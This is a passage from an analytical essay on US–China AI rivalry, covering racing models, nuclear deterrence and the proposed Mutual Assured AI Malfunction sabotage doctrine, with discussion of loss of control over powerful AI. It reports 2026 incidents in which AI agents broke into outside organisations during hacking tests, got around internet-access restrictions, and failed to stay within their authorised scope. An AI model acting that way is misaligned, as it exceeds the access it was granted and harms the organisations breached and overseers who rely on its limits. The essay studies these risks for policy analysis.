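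Sytsma also found that a follower gains much more by intervening while the gap is small than after it has widened. Intervention can delay or prevent dominance that comes from accumulated hardware and experience, but it does little against an intelligence explosion already under way. The follower therefore has much the same incentive to act early as a declining state has in the theory of preventive war.

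### From capability to power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assumes for the sake of argument that AGI exists or is imminent. It argues that AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. To give either country an advantage, AGI would have to perform particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and it may not always do so.

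CNAS proposes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over the global information environment;
- new military capabilities;
- misaligned AI or loss of control over it;
- political effects that follow from the other changes.

Some of these could make the leader weaker. A country that loses control of its AI, or whose society breaks down as AI replaces workers, may have been better off in second place. CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. This recommendation would make little sense if the first country to reach AGI had already won.

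Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military assimilates it. Producing a new drone swarm takes time, but so does putting it into service, which requires training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. AI could shorten some of this work. A government willing to let AI run its factories and arsenals might shorten it a great deal, but would then depend more heavily on AI it may not be able to control.

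Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power would make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. Nobody knows, and the benefits of more computing power may not increase smoothly. They give the example of military traps, where a move looks attractive unless one thinks far enough ahead. An AI that plans slightly past that point may gain a large advantage over one that stops just before it. A small lead could then matter a great deal in some operations and hardly at all in others.

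### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

James Fearon disputes the step from economic growth to military dominance in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it very dangerous to invade. Even enormous economic growth would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival, so a state leading in AI would need either a first strike that disarmed the rival or a nearly perfect defence.

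A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. Fearon doubts that AI could even estimate the chance of success reliably. The defender could add cheap decoys, move its weapons at random, and disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack that got through anyway would probably disable those systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

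Missile defence has similar problems. An opponent could overwhelm a shield with more warheads and decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also avoid the shield by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon notes that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in their own large lakes, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

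The main weakness in the argument is that these countermeasures take time. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have achieved what would have taken a century at the old rate, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had its first deployment. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on their submarines being hard to find. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken existing forces and that restoring them could be expensive and dangerous. But the attacker also has to build and install its new sensors and weapons, so faster discovery would not necessarily leave the defender helpless.

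Rendall and colleagues object that a threat may be hard to imagine without being improbable. They cite a comparison between humans speculating about superintelligence and gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair objection to ruling out a disarming strike, but it does little to show that one is likely. Fearon replies that if we may imagine any power the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect against it. Nobody could trust their own government with such a power either, so it would make little sense to race for it.

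On the evidence so far, Fearon's argument seems stronger than Aschenbrenner's where both sides have large, well-protected nuclear arsenals. It is much less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons, which are most of the world. It also covers only invasion and coercion over vital interests, so a nuclear state could keep its territory and still fall too far behind economically to compete. In the broad sense of elimination used here, its rival would have eliminated it without attacking.

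### Acting on a belief that may be false

Leaders have to decide before anyone knows whether a decisive lead is possible, so their behaviour depends on what they believe. Suppose a government counts domination by a rival as a loss of 100. It thinks that attacking the rival's AI programme would bring a loss of 5 and have an even chance of preventing domination. The attack looks worthwhile if the government believes there is more than a 10% chance that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive lead. If the attack also carries a 10% risk of a nuclear war, counted as a loss of 100, the threshold rises to 30%. A government that believed the chance of a decisive lead was 40% would still attack, even if the true chance were zero.

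Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that deterrence depends less on the actual rate of progress towards AGI than on what decision-makers believe about it. Pruet and colleagues apply the logic of preventive war to a country that is permanently behind in AI. By that logic, the country has little reason to attack if it expects gradual benefits, and more reason if it expects an abrupt jump.

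The belief that a decisive lead is possible can also change how the leading country acts. If Washington expects the winner to dominate, it has reason to hurry and to keep chips from China. Beijing may then infer that Washington wants dominance, and could not easily check this, since outside observers can learn little from looking at a data centre. CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive as a single event that others can observe, in which case governments could disagree about whether a rival already has it.

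Fearon thinks a deliberate nuclear first strike would remain unlikely even if leaders believed their chances had improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other may strike first.

Doubts that AI could give a rival a decisive lead also affect whether a state would attack. Chinese leaders who expect to copy American advances and use them better have no reason to attack American laboratories, and Mueller suggests that they may prefer espionage. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, which makes preventive war less likely. They think a government would be more willing to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

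## How rivalry affects the speed and safety of AI development

A government or company that fears a rival's lead in AI can try to build powerful AI first instead of attacking the rival. But testing and securing an AI system takes time, and a developer in a hurry may do less of both. An accident with a powerful enough system would harm everyone, including the developer and its rival.

### A race between AI teams

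*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

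A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so it gains ε*es*/µ. But it would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

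*s* = µ/(*en*)

or, if µ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

Teams that know their own capability but not their rivals' take fewer precautions the weaker they are. If every team knows every capability, what matters is the gap Δ between the best two. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to set its safety lower than the leader's by Δ. It would then get *s* − Δ instead of (1 − *e*)*s*, which is no improvement as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, and a close race leaves it very little. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

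| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Stronger enmity raises the risk here. Extra teams usually do too, but they can sometimes lower it. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

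More surprisingly, knowing how close a rival is to winning can do harm, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, has a particular reason to cut precautions. In Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war, by contrast, better information prevents wars. That information is about whether a rival has a programme at all, rather than how close it is to winning.

The percentages depend on invented numbers. The model also leaves out agreements to slow down, government regulation, and precautions that help a team win, any of which could make a race safer. In a real market, a company whose AI misbehaves may lose customers, so some safety work probably pays for itself.

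### When a laggard takes the risk

Teams in that model choose once, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states can wait and learn. Each state's knowledge of a technology has three levels and rises by chance over time. In any period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the third level can deploy safely and win. Losing the race harms a state by *e*, which is always less than the harm from a disaster, set at 1.

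If two states are tied at the second level, with *e* at 0.6, and both wait until one of them has mastered the technology, each loses the race half the time, for an average loss of 0.3. If the weaker version has a 50% chance of ending the race at once, deploying it would spare a state half of that loss, or 0.15. Both will therefore wait only if the weaker version carries at least a 15% risk of disaster.

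A state that is one level behind has only an immature version of the technology, which it does not understand well. Stafford and colleagues find that this laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if the immature version would probably fail. Catching up then raises the risk, because both states begin to deploy. But if enmity is high and the immature version has a fair chance of working, the laggard deploys it despite the danger. The leader may respond by taking more risk itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case, the world becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a technology it understands better.

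This seems to contradict the earlier result that a close race is dangerous when everyone knows everyone's capability. The main difference is that Stafford and colleagues allow states to wait for a safer version of the technology, so two equals may each prefer to hold off. How well this describes AI depends on whether developers get better over time at controlling a given level of capability. If they do, the effect of American chip controls could depend on how far behind they leave China. A hostile rival held slightly behind might be more reckless than an equal, while one held far behind might give up. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as advice to widen or narrow such gaps. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, because greater enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

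They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. If the risk is above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one is behind, and they use only the weaker version once they are tied. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy the most powerful version, which the higher risk had deterred them from doing. Larger improvements do reduce the total risk. Smaller ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states are already deploying recklessly.

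### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence count against racing. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give whoever gets it first a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, aware of this advantage, and concerned above all with survival. If both are true, they argue, a race exposes the United States to war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of its own democracy.

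A race could lead to war because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might prefer a limited attack on American data centres to waiting. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons why a rival might not attack, and reject each. Rivals might not know what superintelligence could do, but then the United States has no need to race them. The project might be kept secret, but its energy and construction needs would make it very hard to hide. Rivals might also hold back because they expect to win, but then the race is close and the United States has no time to spare for safety. Espionage adds to the problem. If rivals can steal from the project, the United States gains no lasting lead, but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

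This is stronger evidence of a motive for war than of war being likely. A rival that fully understood the stakes might still fear American nuclear retaliation more. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they don't rule it out.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if an AI could defeat any army, it would be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it. This follows directly from the assumption, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is in general. They add that AI would have to improve extremely fast to give a decisive advantage, and that such speed would leave little time to develop methods of control. This second claim is plausible but less certain, because the same AI might also speed up research on control. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues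 cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

The best reply to this danger comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that a healthy lead would let the United States pause and use some of that lead to work on safety. This would work only if the lead were large and the government wanted to use it that way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government would want to, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

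The third danger is that the few people who control such an AI would gain a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies. They could carry out a coup, and the public would have little chance to set limits beforehand if the AI were developed quickly and in secret. This danger is a strong objection to racing in the name of democracy, but it would not deter a ruler who expected to share that control, and might even attract him.

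Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a stag hunt (they call it a trust dilemma), in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too.

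That low threshold depends on the assumption that winning the race alone is nearly as bad as both sides racing. If a government valued winning alone at 8 and being left behind at −20, it would need to be about 91% confident that its rival would hold back. If it valued winning alone at more than 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing makes sense for the state. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its AI but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Their argument is therefore strongest against people who think superintelligence would be both overwhelmingly powerful and hard to control, and weak against anyone who expects a smaller advantage or is confident of keeping control.

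### Whether a faster race could be safer

In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps defends developing AGI quickly. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI, when states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far a rival has got. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through that period faster would leave less time for mistakes. AGI might then help by forecasting, for example, how an opponent would react to a blockade.

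Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed adds to the danger because it encourages developers to cut corners. He notes that companies used to hold some finished models back for many months, but now often give outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Better procedures might explain part of the change, but he argues that if they explained all of it, companies would fix more of the known problems before release. As evidence that they don't, he cites a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, which OpenAI had to withdraw. He also worries that automated weapons could escalate a conflict before leaders had time to intervene.

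The disagreement is partly about timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of uncertainty that faster development could shorten. Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, faster development can't shorten that period by much, and there is much less time to prepare.

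Kreps also assumes that governments and competing companies can see one another's test results and roughly how much computing power they use. She admits that a state that opens up may lose ground to one that keeps its secrets. A race strengthens that reason for secrecy, so it would tend to remove the openness her argument relies on. Her case for openness seems sound, at least between governments trying to avoid war, but openness doesn't require anyone to develop AI faster.

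### Whether China is racing to AGI

Much of the American case for developing AI quickly rests on the belief that China is trying to get to AGI first. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that this is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. They want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and national plans since 2017 reflect this. China's military also wants better AI. A few companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about achieving AGI, but Chan thinks Chinese industry as a whole is more focused on cheap models, wide adoption and robots.

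Spending is consistent with his account. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 and the four largest American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see in AI the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

This evidence doesn't rule out that China wants to race. Chan attributes China's priorities partly to a shortage of chips and capital, and a government that wanted to race but lacked the means would look much the same. Public plans also reveal little about any secret programme. China is clearly moving at great speed towards independence in chips, through an effort that Chan likens to the Manhattan Project and that American export controls pushed it to hurry. Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas the American company Nvidia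 had held at least 90% before 2023. Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but perhaps to speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

This evidence suggests that American companies are racing one another to AGI with their government's encouragement, while China competes hard in AI without having made AGI its main aim. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race for AGI too if it comes to believe that the United States is doing so.

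### Pauses and calls for a slower pace in 2026

Brundage noted in 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under its new policy it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely matches the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

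Companies nevertheless paused several times that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after that run began, it started releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations during tests. The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

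In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment. President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote him as insisting that "[w]e are leading China, and all others", and count his administration among the critics of regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

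Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

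These pauses show that competition does not fully determine how careful companies are. OpenAI gave up a product launch while its competitors were free to continue, which the simplest racing model would not predict. But the main pauses followed incidents, and the summer ones lasted only weeks. Chinese developers are several months behind, so during such short delays American companies probably had more to fear from one another. Amodei's proposal for coordination would address that fear directly, but companies that have not paused would have to agree, and the US government has declined to require coordination.

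## Sabotage and military strikes against AI projects

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI could try to sabotage the rival's project if it doesn't expect to overtake the rival or persuade it to slow down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states don't make aggressive bids for sole dominance in AI because they expect rivals to sabotage such projects before they succeed. The paper also recommends that states keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armies.

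### A description and a recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt and a great power would rather disrupt a rival's project than submit to its owner. They also claim that governments should make the threat of disruption more reliable, because a world in which the threat works is safer than one in which states race. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, calls these claims descriptive and normative MAIM and finds that several critics confused them. The descriptive claim could be true and the normative one false, for example if states did sabotage one another's AI and this led to a nuclear war.

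The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A state with a second-strike capability can wait to retaliate until it is sure what has happened, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes, because afterwards it may be too weak to act. If the threat of sabotage fails to deter the rival, carrying it out means launching a preventive attack, with the pressure to move early that such attacks involve.

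### When an attack would be worth its cost

Suppose a state is deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project. Let *q* be the chance that the project would give the rival a decisive lead, *r* the chance that an attack would stop it, *L* the loss that the attacker would avoid, and *C* the expected cost of retaliation. The attack is worthwhile if

*q* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The table uses a loss of 100 throughout. The other numbers are equally invented.

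| The rival's project | Chance it would be decisive | Chance an attack stops it | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early and doubtful** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 9 | 20 | No |
| **Advanced, in a few data centres** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 | 20 | Yes |
| **Equally advanced, spread over many sites** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 | 20 | No |
| **Nearly complete, with copies elsewhere** | 0.95 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 20 | No |
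| **Nearly complete, if the attacker uses only a cyberattack** | 0.95 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 5 | Yes |

Spreading a project over many sites protects it because an attacker would have to disable most of them. A nearly complete project is also hard to stop, even though the danger is clearest then. Its developer may already have stored copies of the model in places the attacker doesn't know about, and may be able to use the AI to defend itself or retaliate, which would also increase the attacker's losses. The last row suggests why cyber sabotage is much more likely than bombing. A state might try it with little hope of success if it expected failure to have only minor consequences.

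A state has a reason to attack a rival's project sooner if it expects its chance of success to fall. Suppose that stopping a decisive project is worth 100 to the state, and that an attack does the state 20 worth of harm whether or not it succeeds. The state thinks there is an even chance that the project would be decisive, and an even chance that an attack would stop it. Attacking now has an expected benefit of 25, which leaves a net gain of 5. If the state could wait until it knew whether the project was decisive, and an attack would work just as well then, it would attack only if the project was decisive. Its expected net gain would be 15, so it should wait. But if the rival were about to spread the project over many sites and cut the attacker's chance of success to 0.1, a later attack would do the state more harm than good on average. Waiting would then be worth nothing, and the state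 should attack while it was still unsure. Announcing a plan to harden data centres could therefore provoke the attack that the plan is meant to prevent.

Even a successful attack may only delay a project, as attacks on nuclear programmes usually did. If the attacker had a one-in-three chance of using the delay to catch up or negotiate a settlement, the benefit of 45 in the second row would fall to 15, and the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

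Suppose that racing is worth 30 to the leading state if nobody interferes and −20 if the rival attacks, while stopping is worth 0 if the rival doesn't attack. The leader will stop only if it thinks racing carries more than a 60% chance of attack. It also has to believe that stopping would make it safer. If the rival would attack 80% of the time when the leader raced, racing would be worth −10. But if the rival couldn't tell whether the leader had stopped, and attacked half the time anyway, stopping would also be worth −10, assuming an attack is just as damaging then, and the leader would have no reason to stop. As in Debs and Monteiro's model of secret weapons programmes, poor information can lead a state to attack a rival that has done nothing. MAIM therefore depends on some way to verify that a state has stopped.

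### What the threat requires

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, soon criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubting that a threat of sabotage would be credible, that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable, and that states could agree on a threshold for acting.

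Because a data centre reveals little from outside, a rival would need spies or hackers within the developer to track its progress. Delaney expects China to have them, since American companies probably can't secure themselves well enough to keep them out. He is less sure that China would draw the right conclusion, because it is harder to predict what an unprecedented technology will do for its owner than to find out how close the owner is to building it. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so Chinese leaders might watch American progress closely and still be surprised by the result.

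The risk of attack also depends on the speed of progress, since a rival needs time to respond but has no reason to attack if it can catch up. Delaney thinks a transition of months or years would give China time to notice but still be fast enough to be dangerous, and that a sudden jump would be surprising because progress has been so steady.

A threshold is hard to define because AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. Even the obvious candidate, the point at which AI starts to speed up its own development, arrives gradually. A leader could add computing power in steps too small to seem worth a war, a tactic sometimes called salami slicing. Delaney replies that threats can deter even when nobody knows exactly what would trigger them. NATO has never said precisely what a Russian aircraft would have to do before an ally shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder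 if it knew that nobody would shoot. Delaney also argues that because sabotage can start small, a first cyberattack can serve as a warning to the leader that it has gone too far.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because a pilot who has strayed over a border can turn round in view of both sides, while a developer that has gone past a rival's unstated limit can't easily unlearn what it knows or prove that it has stopped. Small attacks are a better response, provided that the leading developer can tell who carried them out and why. A saboteur who hides his identity to avoid retaliation therefore fails to get the message across.

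Whether sabotage would work depends partly on how concentrated AI computing is. Delaney describes it as currently very centralised and relatively easy to disrupt. The United States might continue in protected underground sites or train a single model across many places, but this would be slow and expensive, and China might catch up in the meantime. He adds that an attacker could tamper with a model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave its owner afraid to use it for military purposes, which would remove much of the advantage without any physical destruction.

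Secret tampering makes a poor deterrent. It can't deter a government that doesn't know about it, and a government that does know can look for the damage and repair it. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a state might enter a confrontation without realising that a rival had compromised its systems, and so take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

The leader also has to believe that its rival would attack. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might mistake a serious threat for a bluff. Both countries also know that an attack on American soil could bring fierce retaliation. China could make its threat more convincing by escalating gradually from cyberattacks to covert physical sabotage to open force. But each step would also give the United States a reason to retaliate, and after several attacks its government may find it harder to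 back down.

### Whether a government would carry it out

Some critics doubt that governments would see the danger in time to take such drastic action. AI Frontiers attributes this doubt to Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* came out soon after the proposal appeared.

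Hendrycks and Adam Khoja responded in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on its data centres, because both do such work even when the stakes are low. They add that many American security analysts already understand why AI matters, and that it would be unwise to assume Chinese analysts are less alert.

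This is a good reply to the claim that states would have no plans, but it is weaker evidence that a leader would use them. Governments considered attacking at least seven nuclear programmes that they did not attack in peacetime, and in several of those cases the officials who drew up the options were not the ones who had to accept the risk. Agencies can prepare attacks routinely, but the head of government would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed power.

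*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), focuses on the politics of preventive war rather than the technology. It lists the conditions that make such a war more or less tempting and applies them to three scenarios in which AGI might lead to one. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

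That second finding reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which a state that is behind attacks the leader. It is plausible under the decision rule above. A government that already has AGI would know much more about its value than one that can only guess whether it would be decisive. It might also have better means of attacking and defending, so *q* and *r* would be higher and *C* lower. However, the United States had a nuclear monopoly and let it lapse. The low probability of war is less of a problem for MAIM than it looks, because Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to rely mainly on sabotage that falls short of war. Deterrence could also work without any attack, in which case a low rate of war would be a sign of success, though it would be hard to distinguish this from a world in which nobody had wanted to race.

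Leaders' beliefs about AI seem to strongly affect the risk of war. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter Import AI, summarised the RAND analysis by saying that the race would make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He saw a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders how much AI could change the world may make them more willing to attack, but leaving them ignorant and hoping that AI proves stabilising is hardly a sound policy either.

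RAND's exercises offer a little evidence that belief in a decisive lead encourages governments to act, and to act in a hurry. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on sessions in which participants advised the American government after the imagined arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting edge to whoever had it first favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. However, participants did not have to face the consequences of their advice, and people who are inclined to be aggressive may also be quicker to believe in a first-mover advantage.

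Delaney has tried to put a number on the descriptive claim. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it can't compete in AI. His estimate has three parts:

1. There is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
2. If so, there is about a 60% chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months.
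3. If both of those hold, there is about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying them gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes. It would be 12.5% if each part were 50%, and 51% if each were 80%. The second part is also difficult to apply because it requires an attack that works. If the United States never raced because it feared such an attack, deterrence would have succeeded completely, but the second condition would not hold. Delaney recognises this possibility elsewhere in the essay, so 25% is best read as a rough chance that attacks and threats will slow AI, not as an estimate of how likely deterrence is to work if states try it.

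Delaney's strongest reason for expecting an attack is the commitment problem, since China could not rely on an American promise to respect its sovereignty. He considers an unusual remedy in which the United States would build into its AI models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and have the models block attempts to create a successor without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a tight constraint. China would also have to confirm that the rule was in the models actually running, which would require more access than any government has offered.

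He also distinguishes an advantage that lets a state get its way from one that lets it do so with almost no losses. If the United States had only the first kind, it might prefer to leave China alone, since it could lose trade, economic growth and perhaps a few cities in a confrontation. Chinese leaders who believed this would have less reason to attack, but they would be risking their country's survival on the US government's judgment that a confrontation was not worth the losses.

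### Whether states should strengthen the threat

To assess the recommendation, Delaney compares three outcomes. MAIM could escalate to nuclear war, it could succeed and lead the United States and China to agree to develop AI slowly together, or China could do nothing while the United States raced ahead alone. He does not say which policy is best, because that depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely each path is to produce AI that people can control, and how much one dislikes sharing the future with the Chinese government.

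Suppose, for example, that a slowdown would raise the chance of controlling superintelligence from 50% to 80%, and that Washington values a future shared with China at 0.8 of a future that it dominates. MAIM is then worth 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) if it succeeds, and a unilateral race is worth 0.5. If a nuclear war is worth nothing, MAIM is better as long as the chance that it leads to one is below about 22%. But if Washington values the shared future at only 0.6, MAIM is worth at most 0.48, and racing is better even with no risk of war. The comparison is biased towards racing, because it assumes that racing without sabotage would never start a war.

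Supporters of MAIM and supporters of racing would want nearly opposite things from data centres. A supporter of MAIM might build them far from cities and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. Delaney adds that such a person might also forgo the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could watch the project and would have less need of missiles to disrupt it. A supporter of racing would harden the sites, spread out the training and threaten severe retaliation. Both should want research into controlling AI and into verification.

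Any government would be reluctant to leave its most important technology open to enemy hackers. Doing so would expose the project to criminals and to thieves who wanted to copy the AI, as well as to states that only wanted to stop it. Governments seem less likely to follow this part of the recommendation than any other, and without it the case for a stable form of MAIM is weaker.

The RAND critics object to the threat itself, which Rehman and colleagues call "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer in AI Frontiers that the critics mistake self-defence for aggression, since a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. General Anderson made nearly the same argument about enemy forces, and both versions have the same weakness. A rival's data centre may be meant for medicine, profit or domination, and often for more than one of these, so a rule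 that permits attacks on bids for dominance also permits attacks on any project that a frightened government believes is one.

Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *AGI Rideout*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the idea of resilience, drawing on measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons without slowing its own progress, though they do not present this as a way to win the race.

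Resilience reduces the loss that an attack would avoid. If a state could limit the harm from a rival's lead to 40 instead of 100, the benefit of attacking the advanced project in the table would fall from 45 to 18, which is less than the cost. Resilience is attractive because it can remove the motive for war without requiring trust in the rival. It would work well against a modest lead but perhaps not at all against an intelligence explosion, which worries supporters of MAIM most. A state that hardened its own AI industry while continuing to race would also alarm its rivals, for the reasons Jervis gave about shields for cities.

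### The CNAS proposal and the reaction to it

The idea of stopping a rival's AI by force reached a much wider audience in August 2026 with the CNAS study *Superpowers and AGI*. The study ends with nine recommendations to American policymakers. One is to run an exercise exploring at what point, and by what means, Washington could try to keep China from reaching AGI. Others are to track the inputs to AGI and to open diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

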